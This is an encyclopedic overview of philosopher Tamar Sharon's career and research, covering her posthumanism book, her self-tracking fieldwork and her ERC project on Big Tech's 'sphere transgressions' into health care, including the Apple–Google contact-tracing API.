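# Tamar Sharon: Career and Research

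## Who is Tamar Sharon, and how did she become a professor at Radboud?

Tamar Sharon (born 1975) is a philosopher who studies how digital technology changes the values people live by, especially in health and medicine. She is professor of philosophy, digitalization and society at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Digitalization here means the spread of digital technology, data collection and automated systems, including AI, into an activity or sector such as health care. She also co-directs iHub, Radboud's research centre on digitalization, and belongs to an expert group that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and technology. She is known largely for her research on the "Googlization of health", her name for the growing role of the largest technology companies in health care and medical research.

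Tamar Sharon holds a chair in philosophy, though none of her university profiles lists a philosophy degree. According to her Radboud University staff page, *Prof. T. Sharon (Tamar)*, she studied history and political theory and has a doctorate in interdisciplinary studies. She reached the chair through a dissertation on a philosophical question, seven years at Maastricht University, and a series of research grants, two of which she won within eight weeks of each other in 2018.

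### A doctorate on the posthuman

Sharon studied at Paris Jussieu and Tel Aviv University, according to *Tamar Sharon*, a speaker profile from ETAPS, a computer science conference where she taught a tutorial on ethics. Neither ETAPS nor Radboud gives the years or says which university awarded which degree. She then earned her doctorate, cum laude, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

Bar-Ilan lists Sharon's dissertation, *Towards a Critical Posthumanism: A Non-humanist Assessment of Emerging Biotechnologies* (2010), under its Program for Hermeneutics and Cultural Studies, which is more exact than the degree's label, "interdisciplinary studies". Her supervisors were Liat Sheffi-Friedman and Noah Efron. Philosophers have long treated hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, as part of their subject, so she was closer to philosophy than the label suggests. Bar-Ilan dates the award to 2 November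 2010, while Radboud, Maastricht and ETAPS date the doctorate to 2011. The later year may be that of the degree ceremony, but none of these sources explains the difference.

The topic was also philosophical. Writers on biotechnology had been arguing over whether techniques such as embryo selection would take people beyond human nature and make them "posthuman". Sharon asked what each side took human nature to be. *Are we becoming "post-human"?*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, summarises her answer, which is that the important disagreement is between those who define human nature by its separation from technology and those who define it by people's dealings with technology. She returned to the question in her book *Human Nature in an Age of Biotechnology* (2014).

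Her thesis won the Mara Beller Prize of the Israeli Society for History and Philosophy of Science in 2011 (some sources, including Radboud's profile, misspell the name as "Bellar"). Maastricht University's *The Mara Beller Prize* describes it as an award for the most promising young scholar and the most outstanding dissertation in the history and philosophy of science, or in science and technology studies. The prize is early evidence that people in and around philosophy considered her work part of their field, regardless of what her degrees were in.

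### Maastricht, and three ways of working

From 2011 to 2018, Sharon worked at Maastricht University, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as an assistant professor. Young Academy of Europe's *Tamar Sharon*, a member profile, places her in the university's science and technology studies (STS) group and lists her as a visiting researcher at King's College London in 2014. Krisis' *Tamar Sharon*, an early author's note in the Dutch journal of contemporary philosophy, lists her as a research fellow in both the STS group and Maastricht's Philosophy Department. She has continued to work across fields, and her research combines three approaches that many scholars keep apart.

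Philosophers of technology study how tools and machines affect the people who live with them. In her thesis, Sharon took up one approach in the field, which holds that technologies mediate between people and their world. An ultrasound scan is a standard example. Once a scan can show that a fetus is developing abnormally, the parents face a decision, and a responsibility, that they could not have had without the machine. On this view, the scanner changes what the parents can know and must choose, so it is not just a neutral instrument. It is also not an outside force acting on a life that would otherwise be free of technology.

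Science and technology studies (STS) looks at how science and technology are made and used in society, often through observation and interviews. An STS researcher would want to spend time in the clinic, watching who operates the scanner, how doctors talk about the image and what the parents do next. STS overlaps with the philosophy of technology. In her 2012 essay *A Cartography of the Posthuman*, Sharon cited Bruno Latour and Andrew Pickering from STS alongside Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek from the philosophy of technology, as scholars who all try to describe how human and non-human things work together.

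Empirical philosophy studies philosophical questions, such as what is good, by interviewing people and observing what they do. In the plan for her later European project, available in the EU's research database CORDIS, Sharon proposed using this approach to study what "the common good" means when a technology company and a public institution do medical research together. She would find out what the participants meant by the term, rather than analyse the concept. She expected several answers, including efficiency, the inclusion of more people and economic growth, and wanted to examine the drawbacks of each in practice.

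A record of what people value does not show what they ought to value, so her project plans do not end with fieldwork. The researchers then critically evaluate the different ideas of the good they have found and try to write norms that ethicists and policymakers could use. Readers have to judge case by case whether the norms follow from the fieldwork, but the design explains why she can call the work philosophy when much of it looks like sociology from the outside.

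### The first grants

Young academics in the Netherlands depend heavily on personal grants, and the main ones come from NWO, the Dutch research council. Its Rubicon grant is for people who have just finished a doctorate. In *Rubicon for young talent* (2011), NWO-I said the grant aimed to keep such people in science by paying for up to two years at a top foreign institute or an excellent Dutch one, and called it a good springboard for the next grant, the Veni. Most Dutch winners go abroad with it, but foreign researchers can also use it to come to the Netherlands, as the University of Groningen's *Rubicon grants for five Groningen researchers* (2013) explains. Sharon used it this way. In the round that Groningen reported, 17 of the 90 applicants succeeded.

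Sharon won her Rubicon in 2012. The note in Krisis describes what seems to be the project, an NWO-funded study of how users of new health technologies resist or reinterpret the message that they are responsible for their own health.

Her Veni grant followed in 2014. Veni, Vidi and Vici grants are for successive career stages, according to the University of Groningen's *VICI Grant (Dutch Science Foundation - NWO)*. A Veni is for researchers up to three years past the doctorate, a Vidi for experienced postdocs up to eight years past it, and a Vici for senior researchers who have already built their own line of research. Maastricht University's news items of the time did not give a title for her Veni project. However, the university's *Two UM nominations for 2015 New Scientist Research Talent* (2015) describes her research at that point as a study of people who track their sleep, diet or blood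 sugar with apps and wearable devices, and of how this affects values such as autonomy and solidarity. Given the timing, this was very likely the Veni project.

In the same item, Maastricht introduced her as "philosopher Tamar Sharon", so the description was in use at least three years before she went to Nijmegen.

On 31 August 2015, at the opening of the academic year, Maastricht University announced that she had won the Edmond Hustinx Prize for Science, which gives a promising young researcher 15,000 euros for a specific project. Her proposal was titled "The Googlization of Medical Research" (Maastricht University, *Dr. Tamar Sharon wins Edmond Hustinx prize for science*, 2015). The prize was much smaller than her later funding, but it shows that she had chosen the subject she would become known for three years before any large funder paid for it.

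### Two large grants and a move

In 2018 Sharon won a Vidi grant, close to the end of the period in which she could apply. A Vidi pays for five years of research and is meant to let the winner hire staff and set up a group. *Six Vidi grants for talented UM researchers*, published by Maastricht University, lists her among the university's six winners, who received 800,000 euros each. NWO made 86 awards from 571 admissible applications, or about 15 percent. Sharon was still at Maastricht at the time, and she is not among the Nijmegen winners that Radboudumc (2018), the university hospital there, announced on 1 June.

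Less than eight weeks later, Sharon received a second award, from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research. Its Starting Grants go to scientists two to seven years past the doctorate and, like the Vidi, are for forming a group, as Radboud explains in *ERC Starting Grants*. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants 2018 List of Principal Investigators* (2018), dated 26 July, lists her study of the Googlization of health as "The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good. An Empirical-Philosophical Study", or "Digital Good" for short. It gives her host institution as Maastricht University because the ERC printed each applicant's employer at the time of application.

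CORDIS gives a Nijmegen address for the grant's host institution. A copy of the EU's project data on the website Opendata, web and dolomites lists the grant at Radboud's parent foundation from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2023, with a budget of 1,323,473 euros. The Young Academy of Europe lists Sharon's time at Maastricht as ending in 2018, so she must have changed universities in the second half of that year or around the start of 2019. None of her public profiles gives the exact date.

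Vidi grants gave their holders a good deal of bargaining power, because at the time NWO awarded them to individuals and left the choice of university open. Erasmus Magazine, the journal of the university in Rotterdam, reported on the 2018 round that winners often shopped around among universities, and that NWO planned to stop this by asking for a guarantee from a host in advance. Sharon could therefore bring money for a research group to the university that hired her. Radboud has not published its reasons for hiring her. The money can't have hurt her chances, but it shouldn't be taken as the only reason.

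### Professor in Nijmegen

Her first post at Radboud was already in philosophy. The Young Academy of Europe's profile, which predates her promotion, lists her as associate professor in philosophy of technology and scientific director of iHub, whose full name was then the Interdisciplinary Hub for Security, Privacy and Data Governance.

Sharon seems to have become both a full professor and head of department between 2019 and 2022, though no public source gives an exact date for either appointment. *Tamar Sharon*, a speaker profile for the 2022 edition of PublicSpaces' Dutch conference on public digital space, lists her as professor, co-director of iHub and chair of the Department of Ethics and Political Philosophy. Radboud University already called her professor of philosophy, digitalization and society in *Tamar Sharon appointed to European Group on Ethics*, which announced that the European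 Commission had chosen her as an adviser on 26 January but did not give the year. Radboud's current profile of her does not mention the department chair, so she may no longer hold that position.

Sharon runs a philosophy department without having a philosophy degree, but her training and earlier work were close to the field. She studied political theory, which overlaps with political philosophy, and both her doctoral programme and her thesis topic were philosophical. Maastricht had given her a place among its philosophers, and the ERC had funded a project with "philosophical" in its title. Her chair, in philosophy, digitalization and society, also calls for more than training in philosophy, and Radboud lists her as a professor in its Institute for Computing and Information Sciences as well. The university has not publicly explained its choice, so this account is a reconstruction from her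 record, but the appointment looks consistent with that record.

### Academies, and the last rung

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) made her a member on 16 May 2024, according to iHub's *Prof. Tamar Sharon has been appointed as new member* (2024). The academy has about 600 members, who are nominated by other scholars and serve for life. She was one of 17 new members that year. Radboud University credited her work on the Googlization of health with making people around the world aware of what technology companies were doing in medicine. She is also a scientific member of the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (KHMW), founded in 1752 and the oldest learned society in the country. Radboud reported her election in an undated notice, *Tamar Sharon appointed as Scientific Member of the Royal Holland Society*. She and her iHub colleagues have also won an Ammodo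 Science Award, worth 1.2 million euros to the group, according to Radboud University's *Ammodo Science Award for Tamar Sharon and iHub*.

Sharon received a Vici, the most senior of NWO's career grants, on 26 February 2026, fourteen years after her Rubicon. Radboud lists it under the 2025 round in *Vici grants*. NWO awarded 39 Vici grants in that round, each worth up to 1.5 million euros over five years, according to Radboud's *Vici grants for research into obesity, gender-related violence, and digitisation*. Sharon's project, DigiPub, studies how public sectors such as health care and education can keep control of their own affairs and preserve their values as they digitalize. The project's methods include moral philosophy, empirical philosophy, STS and critical data studies, which examines the power that comes with collecting data, according to iHub's *Prof. Tamar Sharon Awarded Prestigious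 NWO VICI Grant* (2026).

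## What did she argue about biotechnology and self-tracking before Radboud?

While at Maastricht, Sharon took part in two debates about technology and the body. One was about biotechnology and human nature, the subject of her thesis and of *Human Nature in an Age of Biotechnology*, published in October 2013 (copyright 2014). The other was about self-tracking with apps and wearable devices. In both, she thought enthusiasts and critics poorly understood how people live with technology.

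In the book she defends what she calls mediated posthumanism, the view that technology is always part of being human and that people shape themselves through their interactions with it. She develops this view by sorting other writers into four groups and looking for what each group leaves out.

### Four kinds of posthumanism

Sharon uses "posthumanism" more broadly than most people would. The Brussels philosopher Yoni Van Den Eede explains in *Where Is the Human?* (2014), his review of her book, that she uses it as a technical term for any attempt to rethink the human being in response to biotechnology. It therefore includes people who dread a posthuman future.

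The dystopic posthumanists oppose using technology to change human beings beyond accepted limits. Sharon cites the American political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment. He believes social values depend on this nature. He can't find its essence in any single trait, so he calls that essence "Factor X".

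Liberal posthumanists want to improve the human condition with technology wherever possible. Many, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities far beyond their present range. They often present this as ordinary, saying that taking Ritalin to concentrate is like drinking a strong cup of coffee.

Radical posthumanists also welcome biotechnology, but because it blurs the line between nature and technology. The best known is Donna Haraway, whose "Cyborg Manifesto" made the cyborg, part organism and part machine, a political figure. People have long appealed to nature to justify hierarchies of sex and race, so Haraway and others see a chance for liberation when it becomes hard to tell what is natural. One of their examples is fertility treatment, which weakens the idea of a "natural" family by allowing gay, lesbian and single people to become parents.

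Methodological posthumanists such as Bruno Latour and Peter-Paul Verbeek have a more modest aim, which is to find better concepts for describing what people and things do together. For Latour, a speed bump takes an active part in traffic because it changes how people drive. Verbeek goes further and argues that devices help settle moral questions because they shape the situations in which people have to decide.

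### What transhumanists and their opponents share

Sharon argues that Fukuyama and Bostrom share a mistaken view of the human being, even though they seem like opposites and most of the public debate takes place between their camps.

Both camps rely on ideas about human nature. Fukuyama obviously does, but liberal posthumanists do too, even though they call their opponents' appeals to nature unreliable intuitions. Bostrom and Julian Savulescu write that people stripped of all their technological aids would perhaps not be "fully human". The biotechnology writer Gregory Stock warned that a ban on enhancement would deny "our essential nature". On this view, humans naturally strive to improve themselves, so a ban would harm human nature, just as Fukuyama thinks enhancement would.

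Both camps also separate the person from the technology. Dystopic posthumanists see technology as an outside force that presses in on people, so they need a boundary between treating a disease, which they accept, and enhancing a healthy person, which they don't. The separation is less obvious in the liberal camp, because transhumanists are happy to merge the body with machines, but Sharon thinks they leave the self untouched. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, holds that a self is a pattern of information that could move from the brain to some other material. On this view, the body can change completely while the same self keeps making decisions and using technology as its tool.

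Sharon's alternative draws on a distinction from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. One can see technology as a prosthesis added to an already complete human being, or one can hold that humans were never complete without it. Sharon takes the second view. She argues that surrogate mothers and people with brain implants are evidence that the division between humans and technology no longer holds.

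These examples support her argument less than she suggests, because Fukuyama could accept them all and call them the damage he warned about. Her stronger argument is that people have always lived with and through technology. If so, there is no untouched human nature for biotechnology to spoil or perfect.

### Power and the self

Radical and methodological posthumanists already accept this, so Sharon builds on their work. But she argues that the radicals' idea of power is out of date. They celebrate the cyborg because it breaks down fixed categories. This makes sense as resistance to what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called disciplinary power, which works by enclosing, sorting and ranking people. But Haraway herself says that a newer form of power has replaced the old hierarchies and no longer depends on their categories. Biotechnology companies have also taken up the language of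 flexibility and crossing boundaries. Mixing categories therefore seems unlikely to threaten this newer form of power, which benefits from such mixing.

The radicals also tend to repeat one story, in which a technology promises to overturn an old category and then conservative laws or habits restore it. Sharon thinks the outcome is often different. She cites Helena Ragoné's 1994 study of surrogate motherhood, in which everyone involved worked to make sense of a birth with more than one possible mother. They played down the surrogate's genetic contribution and stressed that there would have been no birth without the adoptive mother's wish for a child. They neither abolished natural motherhood nor restored the old version of it. In Sharon's phrase, nature had become "both given and given to control".

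The methodological posthumanists leave a different gap. Latour and his colleagues are good at showing that objects act, but they say little about what this means for the person, including in what sense a person's intentions still belong to them if those intentions are spread over their tools. Andrew Pickering and Don Ihde want to keep some difference between people and things, but Sharon finds no worked-out account of the self in either.

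She turns to Foucault's late work for this. His earlier books had described how power makes people into the subjects they are. In his last years he studied how people, including ancient Greeks and Romans, worked on themselves to become a certain kind of person. He called these practices "technologies of the self". A person formed by power can still reflect on how it formed her and try to steer the process, so the practices don't require a free self that stands outside power. In the chapter *Posthuman Subjectivity*, Sharon applies the same reasoning to technology. Devices and treatments shape people, but people can take an active attitude to that shaping, and biotechnologies can themselves be technologies of the self.

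### A test case: living with genetic risk

The book's last case study is about genetics. Critics of genetic medicine had warned of "geneticization", meaning that people would come to see themselves as products of their genes and resign themselves to their fate. Sharon agrees that people increasingly describe themselves in genetic terms, but she disputes that they become resigned.

She draws part of her evidence from research on genes, where simple explanations compete with much messier ones. A well-known 2003 study followed 847 people from birth to age 26 and linked a variant of a serotonin gene to depression after stressful events. In 2009, other researchers reanalysed the data and found no such link.

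The rest of her case depends on what people do with genetic knowledge. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow had studied French families with muscular dystrophy in the 1990s. The families gave blood samples to researchers and helped to fund genome research, a more active role than patients had traditionally taken. They had not chosen the gene, but what they chose to do about it became part of who they were. Sharon calls this a "genetically responsible" self. It has both features she wants, because technology has changed how these people understand themselves and they use that understanding to shape their lives.

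The French families are a favourable example, however. Sharon also notes that in the mid-1990s about 90 percent of pregnancies with a diagnosis of Down's syndrome in France, Britain and the United States ended in abortion. So many couples may have made the same choice because of their own values or because they yielded to pressure. Her framework allows for both explanations but gives no obvious way to tell which is right.

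### What the critics said

In 2015, the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a *Book Symposium on Human Nature in an Age of Biotechnology*, with contributions from Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, Michael Hauskeller, Sharon herself and others. In *Humanism and the Mediated Self*, Hauskeller called Sharon's book excellent but criticized its main distinction. He doubted that anyone today holds the view of humans as self-contained and autonomous that Sharon attributes to both sides of the enhancement debate.

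He argued that transhumanists treat autonomy as a value, not as a fact, and want enhancement because they think people are not yet autonomous enough. They are not attached to a fixed self either, since many would happily become something unrecognisable or let machines replace them. Members of the dystopic camp tend to emphasise how vulnerable people are and how much they depend on one another.

Sharon's earlier work contains a partial answer. Kurzweil's theory needs something that stays the same when a mind moves to a computer, so at least one leading transhumanist fits her description. Her description is harder to defend for the dystopic group. She herself says that the philosopher Michael Sandel wants to protect the "gifted" side of life, the part that people receive and do not choose, and this aim does not fit easily with a belief in the sovereign self.

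Hauskeller also turned Sharon's accusation against her. She says that people can respond to technology in unexpected ways and use it to live by their own hopes and values. He replied that they can do so only if they really have some autonomy, and he thought she was right to be a humanist on this point. Sharon can say, with Foucault, that this freedom develops inside relations of power and is never complete, but Hauskeller's point was that hardly anyone had thought it was. Her view seems closer to a moderate humanism than the word "posthumanism" suggests.

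His last objection was the practical one that people still have to decide which technologies they want, whatever they believe about human nature. Van Den Eede made a similar point and added a harder objection, that people usually act with a technology before they notice what it does to them, so it is unclear how they could steer its influence as carefully as Sharon hopes.

He also found her synthesis somewhat in line with Verbeek's 2011 book *Moralizing Technology*, and saw her real innovation in the map of the debate and the case studies. This seems fair. Sharon had already named Verbeek as an important inspiration and credited him with doing the most to connect Foucault's ethics to the idea of technological mediation. She extended that work to biotechnology and added the argument that nature is both given and open to control.

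### Healthy citizens

Sharon's next subject was the demand that people take responsibility for their own health. In April 2012, at the conference *Genetics and Society*, she gave a talk on "healthy citizenship", the ideal of a citizen who manages personal health risks and so relieves the public health system. Supporters say this gives patients more control, but critics see it as a way for governments to withdraw care while training people to police themselves.

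She developed her answer in *Healthy citizenship beyond autonomy and discipline* (2015), an article on genetic testing. Many of the critics take their idea of discipline from Foucault, who questioned the simple opposition between freedom and power. Sharon objected that they bring the opposition back when they treat discipline as the absence of freedom. If a woman takes a genetic test her doctor recommends, the critics can see only obedience, even if she later uses the result for her own purposes.

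### The Quantified Self

Sharon looked at such purposes directly among members of the Quantified Self, a movement of people who record and study data about their own bodies and habits. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, two editors at *Wired* magazine, had founded it in 2007, and it had grown to more than 60,000 members. At its meetings, people present a project by saying what they did, how they did it and what they learned. In *Self-Tracking for Health and the Quantified Self*, published in 2016 and in print in 2017, Sharon used observations and interviews from these meetings and from conferences held between 2013 and 2015.

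She first set out the debate over self-tracking as three disputes, and argued that both sides in each appeal to the same value. On autonomy, enthusiasts promise patients more control, while critics such as the sociologist Deborah Lupton describe self-tracking as self-surveillance. On solidarity, one side says that healthy habits relieve a strained public system, and the other that they excuse the state from its duties. On authenticity, one side says that numbers may reveal a truer self, and the other that they may estrange people from what they feel.

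Sharon asked how people put the values into practice, without taking sides. She adopted this approach from scholars such as Annemarie Mol and later used it in her European project.

Much of what she found on autonomy counts against the view that self-trackers obediently monitor themselves. One woman who tracked her grief after her mother's sudden death had rejected the existing mood apps because they seemed designed for people who wanted their sadness to go away. She built a spreadsheet with her own categories instead. Others chose their own variables to find out what disturbed their sleep. They shared the general enthusiasm for self-improvement, but they did not simply accept other people's standards of health.

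On solidarity, Sharon disputed the common charge that self-tracking is narcissistic. Members used numbers to talk about things they would otherwise find hard to mention. One explained that it was easier to say "I go to the toilet 12 times a day" and ask how often others went than to announce a bladder problem. Some also gave their data to researchers. Sharon cited a definition of solidarity as a shared willingness to take on burdens for others, and admitted that speaking at a meeting barely meets it. She also acknowledged that a circle of well-off enthusiasts leaves most people out.

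"From data fetishism to quantifying selves" (2016), which Sharon wrote with Dorien Zandbergen, challenged the charge of "data fetishism", or blind faith in numbers. They also looked at members of the movement, and found that trackers valued data for reasons other than its supposed objectivity. Recording could make trackers more attentive to their daily lives, help them resist social norms, or give them a way to tell others about themselves. In her own paper, Sharon used this work to discuss authenticity. Trackers often checked the numbers against how they felt and tried to bring the two into line, and several spoke of data as material for a story about themselves.

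As in the book, Sharon takes a debate with two entrenched sides and looks for what they have in common, here an unrealistic idea of the user as either a rational consumer or a dupe. Foucault's technologies of the self also fit the trackers well. In the book she had quoted him on the ancient habit of keeping notes about oneself to reread later, and the grief spreadsheet is a modern version of that habit. The main change is that she did her own fieldwork, whereas for surrogacy and genetic risk she had relied on other people's.

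Sharon acknowledged that this fieldwork was limited because Quantified Self members are early adopters who track themselves by choice, and many can modify their devices. People who speak at such conferences are also likely to present themselves as independent. She named chronic patients, older people and those who give up tracking as groups to study next. Her results show that self-tracking need not be submissive or selfish, but they can't show how often it is, especially among employees whose insurance premiums depend on their step counts.

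Most users also don't control their data the way the woman with the spreadsheet did. Their devices send it to a manufacturer. By the time Sharon's paper appeared, Apple and Google were already working with leading universities to use such data in medical research.

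## What did her European Research Council project do and find?

Sharon's project, Digital Good, studied what happens to medicine when the largest technology companies get involved. Her team concluded that these companies can reshape health care and make it depend on them even when they respect privacy, and that officials and doctors often invite them in. To explain why this can be unjust, the team developed the idea of "sphere transgression", in which a company turns its lead in digital technology into power over other parts of society.

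### Two papers before the project

In *The Googlization of health research* (2016), Sharon grouped the ethical problems under research quality, privacy and informed consent, and new power imbalances between those who control data and infrastructure and those who don't. She singled out the power imbalances because they could affect what researchers study in the future.

In her next paper on the subject, "When digital health meets digital capitalism, how many common goods are at stake?" (2018), Sharon examined how people publicly justified the companies' work in health. She found appeals to innovation, inclusion and solidarity, among other values. She later recalled in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021) that many of the statements treated health itself as the highest good.

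Sharon's ERC project set out to address the problem of judging between different ideas of the common good. If companies, hospitals and patients disagree about what the common good is, it isn't enough to ask that a partnership serve it.

### People and cases

Digital Good (grant number 804985) was due to end in December 2023, but CORDIS's *The Digital Disruption of Health Research and the Common Good* dates its last reporting period to 30 June 2024, so it seems to have run for an extra six months. Sharon's team included Marthe Stevens, Andrew Hoffman, Steven Kraaijeveld, Lotje Siffels and Marjolein Lanzing. They worked on several cases, including these five:

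- The Personalized Parkinson's Project is a partnership between Radboud's university hospital and Verily, the life sciences company of Google's parent, Alphabet.
- Apple and Google built software in 2020 for apps that warned people of contact with COVID-19.
- Medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States used Apple's ResearchKit to run clinical studies through iPhones.
- Microsoft, Huawei and other companies lobbied over the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health data.
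- Verily and Apple worked on a digital biomarker for Parkinson's disease, meaning a sign of the disease that a device can measure.

The Parkinson's partnership involved the hospital of Sharon's own university, which may have made it easier to study and perhaps more awkward to criticize.

Sharon originally planned to develop a framework for governing personal health data, according to CORDIS's *Digital health research and collective welfare*. The team instead developed a theory about the independence of whole sectors, in which data plays a smaller part.

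### How the team judged the companies' involvement

Many critics describe the Googlization of health as an invasion by the market. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer calls this the "hostile worlds" doctrine, because it treats the market and the rest of life as separate and sees contact between them as corrupting. Sharon agreed that commerce was a danger but noticed that the companies' defenders rarely used market arguments. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that ResearchKit made no money and that Apple built it because it would be good for society. The scientists in the Parkinson's project wrote that Verily's analytical skills would help them answer important research questions.

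Sharon accepted that companies may say such things to hide their interest in profit, but she thought the statements still mattered. They can influence what engineers build, and doctors and scientists outside the companies make similar ones.

The team therefore started by studying justifications, using a method from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. They argued that people in a dispute draw on a limited number of shared ideas about what is good for everyone, which they called "orders of worth". The industrial order values efficiency and expertise, the civic order values equality and solidarity, and the domestic order values tradition and family ties. Sharon added a "vitalist" order, which puts health first. When Cook says that Apple is "democratizing" medical data, he appeals to the civic order. Verily's chief medical officer, Jessica Mega, appeals to the industrial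 order when she talks about the infrastructure needed for the next wave of data.

Sharon turned to *Spheres of Justice* (1983), by the political philosopher Michael Walzer, to judge between the values found with this method. Walzer divides social life into spheres, such as medicine, education and politics, each with its own goods and fair way of distributing them. Medical care should go to those who need it and jobs to those who merit them, while the market works by free exchange. Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere, but he objects when an advantage in one sphere brings advantages in others, for example when wealth buys political influence. He calls this a form of tyranny.

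In *Sphere transgressions*, Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) add a digital sphere to Walzer's list. They argue that Big Tech companies gained their lead there largely on merit, by making good digital products. The companies commit a sphere transgression when they convert this lead into power in another sphere, such as health, where it gives them no right to power. As more sectors digitalize and want digital expertise, that expertise becomes what Walzer calls a dominant good, one that gives its owners command of many other goods.

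Sharon uses the civic order to show how the two steps fit together. Patients have gained from more equal relationships with their doctors. But if civic values push out domestic ones, medicine may lose some of the care and trust that came with the doctor's older, more paternal role. People may also come to feel obliged to share their data. By analysing justifications, Sharon can identify this change, and Walzer's theory gives her a reason to ask whether it belongs in medicine.

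### The contact-tracing case

Contact tracing means finding and warning people who have been near someone infectious. In spring 2020, many governments wanted phone apps to speed it up. On 10 April, Apple and Google announced an application programming interface (API), software that governments could use to build such apps. They released it to health officials in May, according to *Contact Tracing Apps*.

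With the API, each phone sent out random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored the codes of phones nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to share their codes, other phones compared these with the ones they had stored and warned their owners of a match. The system did not record locations.

Governments disagreed about where the matching should happen. Singapore and Australia used centralized apps, which sent the data to an authority that worked out whom to warn. Many privacy experts feared that this would give the state too much information, and a group of European academics had designed a decentralized alternative called DP-3T, which the API closely resembled. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, quickly backed the companies' plan.

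In *Blind-sided by privacy?*, Sharon (2020) argued that people who praised the API's privacy had overlooked two sphere transgressions. The first was into health. Human contact tracers ask what people were doing together, where and for how long. Some phones could detect a signal from up to 30 metres away, even through a wall that would have stopped the virus. Tracers also win people's trust and check that they have food and child care for a two-week quarantine, which a notification can't do. Some public health officials preferred a centralized system because it let them filter out false alarms. Sharon thought participants in the debate had dismissed these officials' expertise by treating "centralized" as another word for surveillance.

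Part of this complaint applies to any such app, since a government's own Bluetooth app would have had the same trouble with walls. The part specific to the companies is their refusal to support centralized matching.

That refusal was also a transgression into politics. French officials, who were building a centralized app, asked for a way around the restriction, and the companies turned them down. A representative of Latvia, which adopted the API, described talks with the companies as running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*, a literature review, reports more generally that Google and Apple controlled which apps could use the API and how long it would operate in a region.

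The European Parliament had also called for decentralization and several governments had chosen it, so the companies did not impose it on an unwilling Europe. France was free to choose otherwise, at the risk that its app would work less well. But Sharon's argument doesn't depend on whether decentralization was the better choice, because voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision about public health but have no such power over Apple or Google.

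### What the project found

CORDIS lists three harms that the team thought existing criticism had missed, including an unfair return to the public, as when a company exploits public data without fair compensation, and the gradual reshaping of health care to suit technology companies. Sharon pointed to Alphabet's involvement in Parkinson's research, which followed Google co-founder Sergey Brin's discovery that he carries a hereditary form of the disease. Parkinson's research is clearly worth funding, but one founder's family history is a poor basis for deciding which diseases to fund.

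The remaining harm is dependence. Sharon's clearest example is Google Classroom, which helped schools during lockdown. In an interview with Riemens in *Thinking beyond privacy*, she said "we have become too dependent" on it.

The team also concluded that concern about privacy can help the companies expand. If regulators and hospitals ask only whether a company complies with privacy law, a company that complies can keep moving into the sector.

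Governments also played a part. In March 2020, officials in Washington and London invited technology companies to meetings about the pandemic. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, then announced that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, would lead a commission on the state's use of technology after the pandemic. Sharon connects such invitations, especially in the United States and Britain, with decades of outsourcing and budget cuts that left governments less able to do the work themselves.

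Radboud University's *Digital Good* says that doctors and other medical professionals also sought the companies' expertise. Stevens interviewed researchers who used ResearchKit and found that they "made do" with it, finding ways to use it for their own purposes rather than simply welcoming or resisting it. They kept some freedom to act, much as Sharon's self-trackers had, which complicates the idea that the companies were invading the sector.

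The team saw these invitations as part of a wider technosolutionism, the belief that complex social problems have simple technological solutions. Siffels and Sharon's *Where technology leads, the problems follow* examines technosolutionism through the Dutch contact-tracing app. The team concluded that design ethics, which tries to build good values into technology, is poorly placed to deal with this belief. The contact-tracing debate suggests that this is because experts in privacy by design could improve an app, but their method began only after someone had decided that an app was needed.

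### A public record of Big Tech's expansion

In April 2022 the team launched Sphere Transgression Watch, a website that tracks nine American and Chinese technology companies across sectors such as health, education, agriculture and law. Users can move along a timeline, choose a company or a sphere, and read the sources, which include newspaper articles, blogs and company websites. The team collects entries and invites others to send in more. The data was still incomplete at launch, according to Innovation Origins' *You can now keep track of what Big Brother is watching* (2022).

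The record is good evidence that the same few companies are active in many sectors, and it gives researchers dated examples to follow up.

It is much weaker evidence of influence. Companies publicize projects that may later achieve little, and journalists cover some sectors more than others. A rise in entries could therefore reflect more activity, more reporting or more volunteers. Because the site follows only nine companies, it can't show whether they behave differently from, say, drug companies that move into digital health.

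An entry also can't establish that a company has done anything wrong. iHub writes on *Sphere Transgression Watch* that transgressions "may be beneficial", and Sharon told Riemens that her team still had to work out how to identify a transgression. Despite its name, the site is best read as a list of cases to investigate.

### A gap in EU law

In a 2023 article, Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert applied the theory to European regulation. They considered the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and newer measures such as the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. They concluded that these laws do not properly address unfair returns, the reshaping of sectors or new dependencies.

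IViR's *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), the announcement of a lecture on the article, summarizes their reasons. EU digital law protects personal data, but some transgressions don't involve data. Apple and Google, for example, gained influence over contact tracing even though they gave up access to the data. The law also concentrates on civil and political rights, although social and economic rights may be at greater risk. Finally, the law is meant to make markets fairer, but Sharon and Gellert don't think health and education should be treated as markets. More competition between suppliers of school software, for instance, might lower the price without giving teachers more say over how children learn.

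The argument is convincing for EU digital law. But member states largely run their own hospitals and schools, which can refuse a contract or set terms in it. Other law may therefore fill a gap in EU digital law, although the gap may still leave a single hospital to bargain with a much larger company.

### Objections to the framework

Some of the main objections come from Sharon and her co-authors, and others from a special issue on sphere transgressions that they introduced in 2024. Nearly all the issue's contributors had attended the team's workshops, so they were sympathetic critics.

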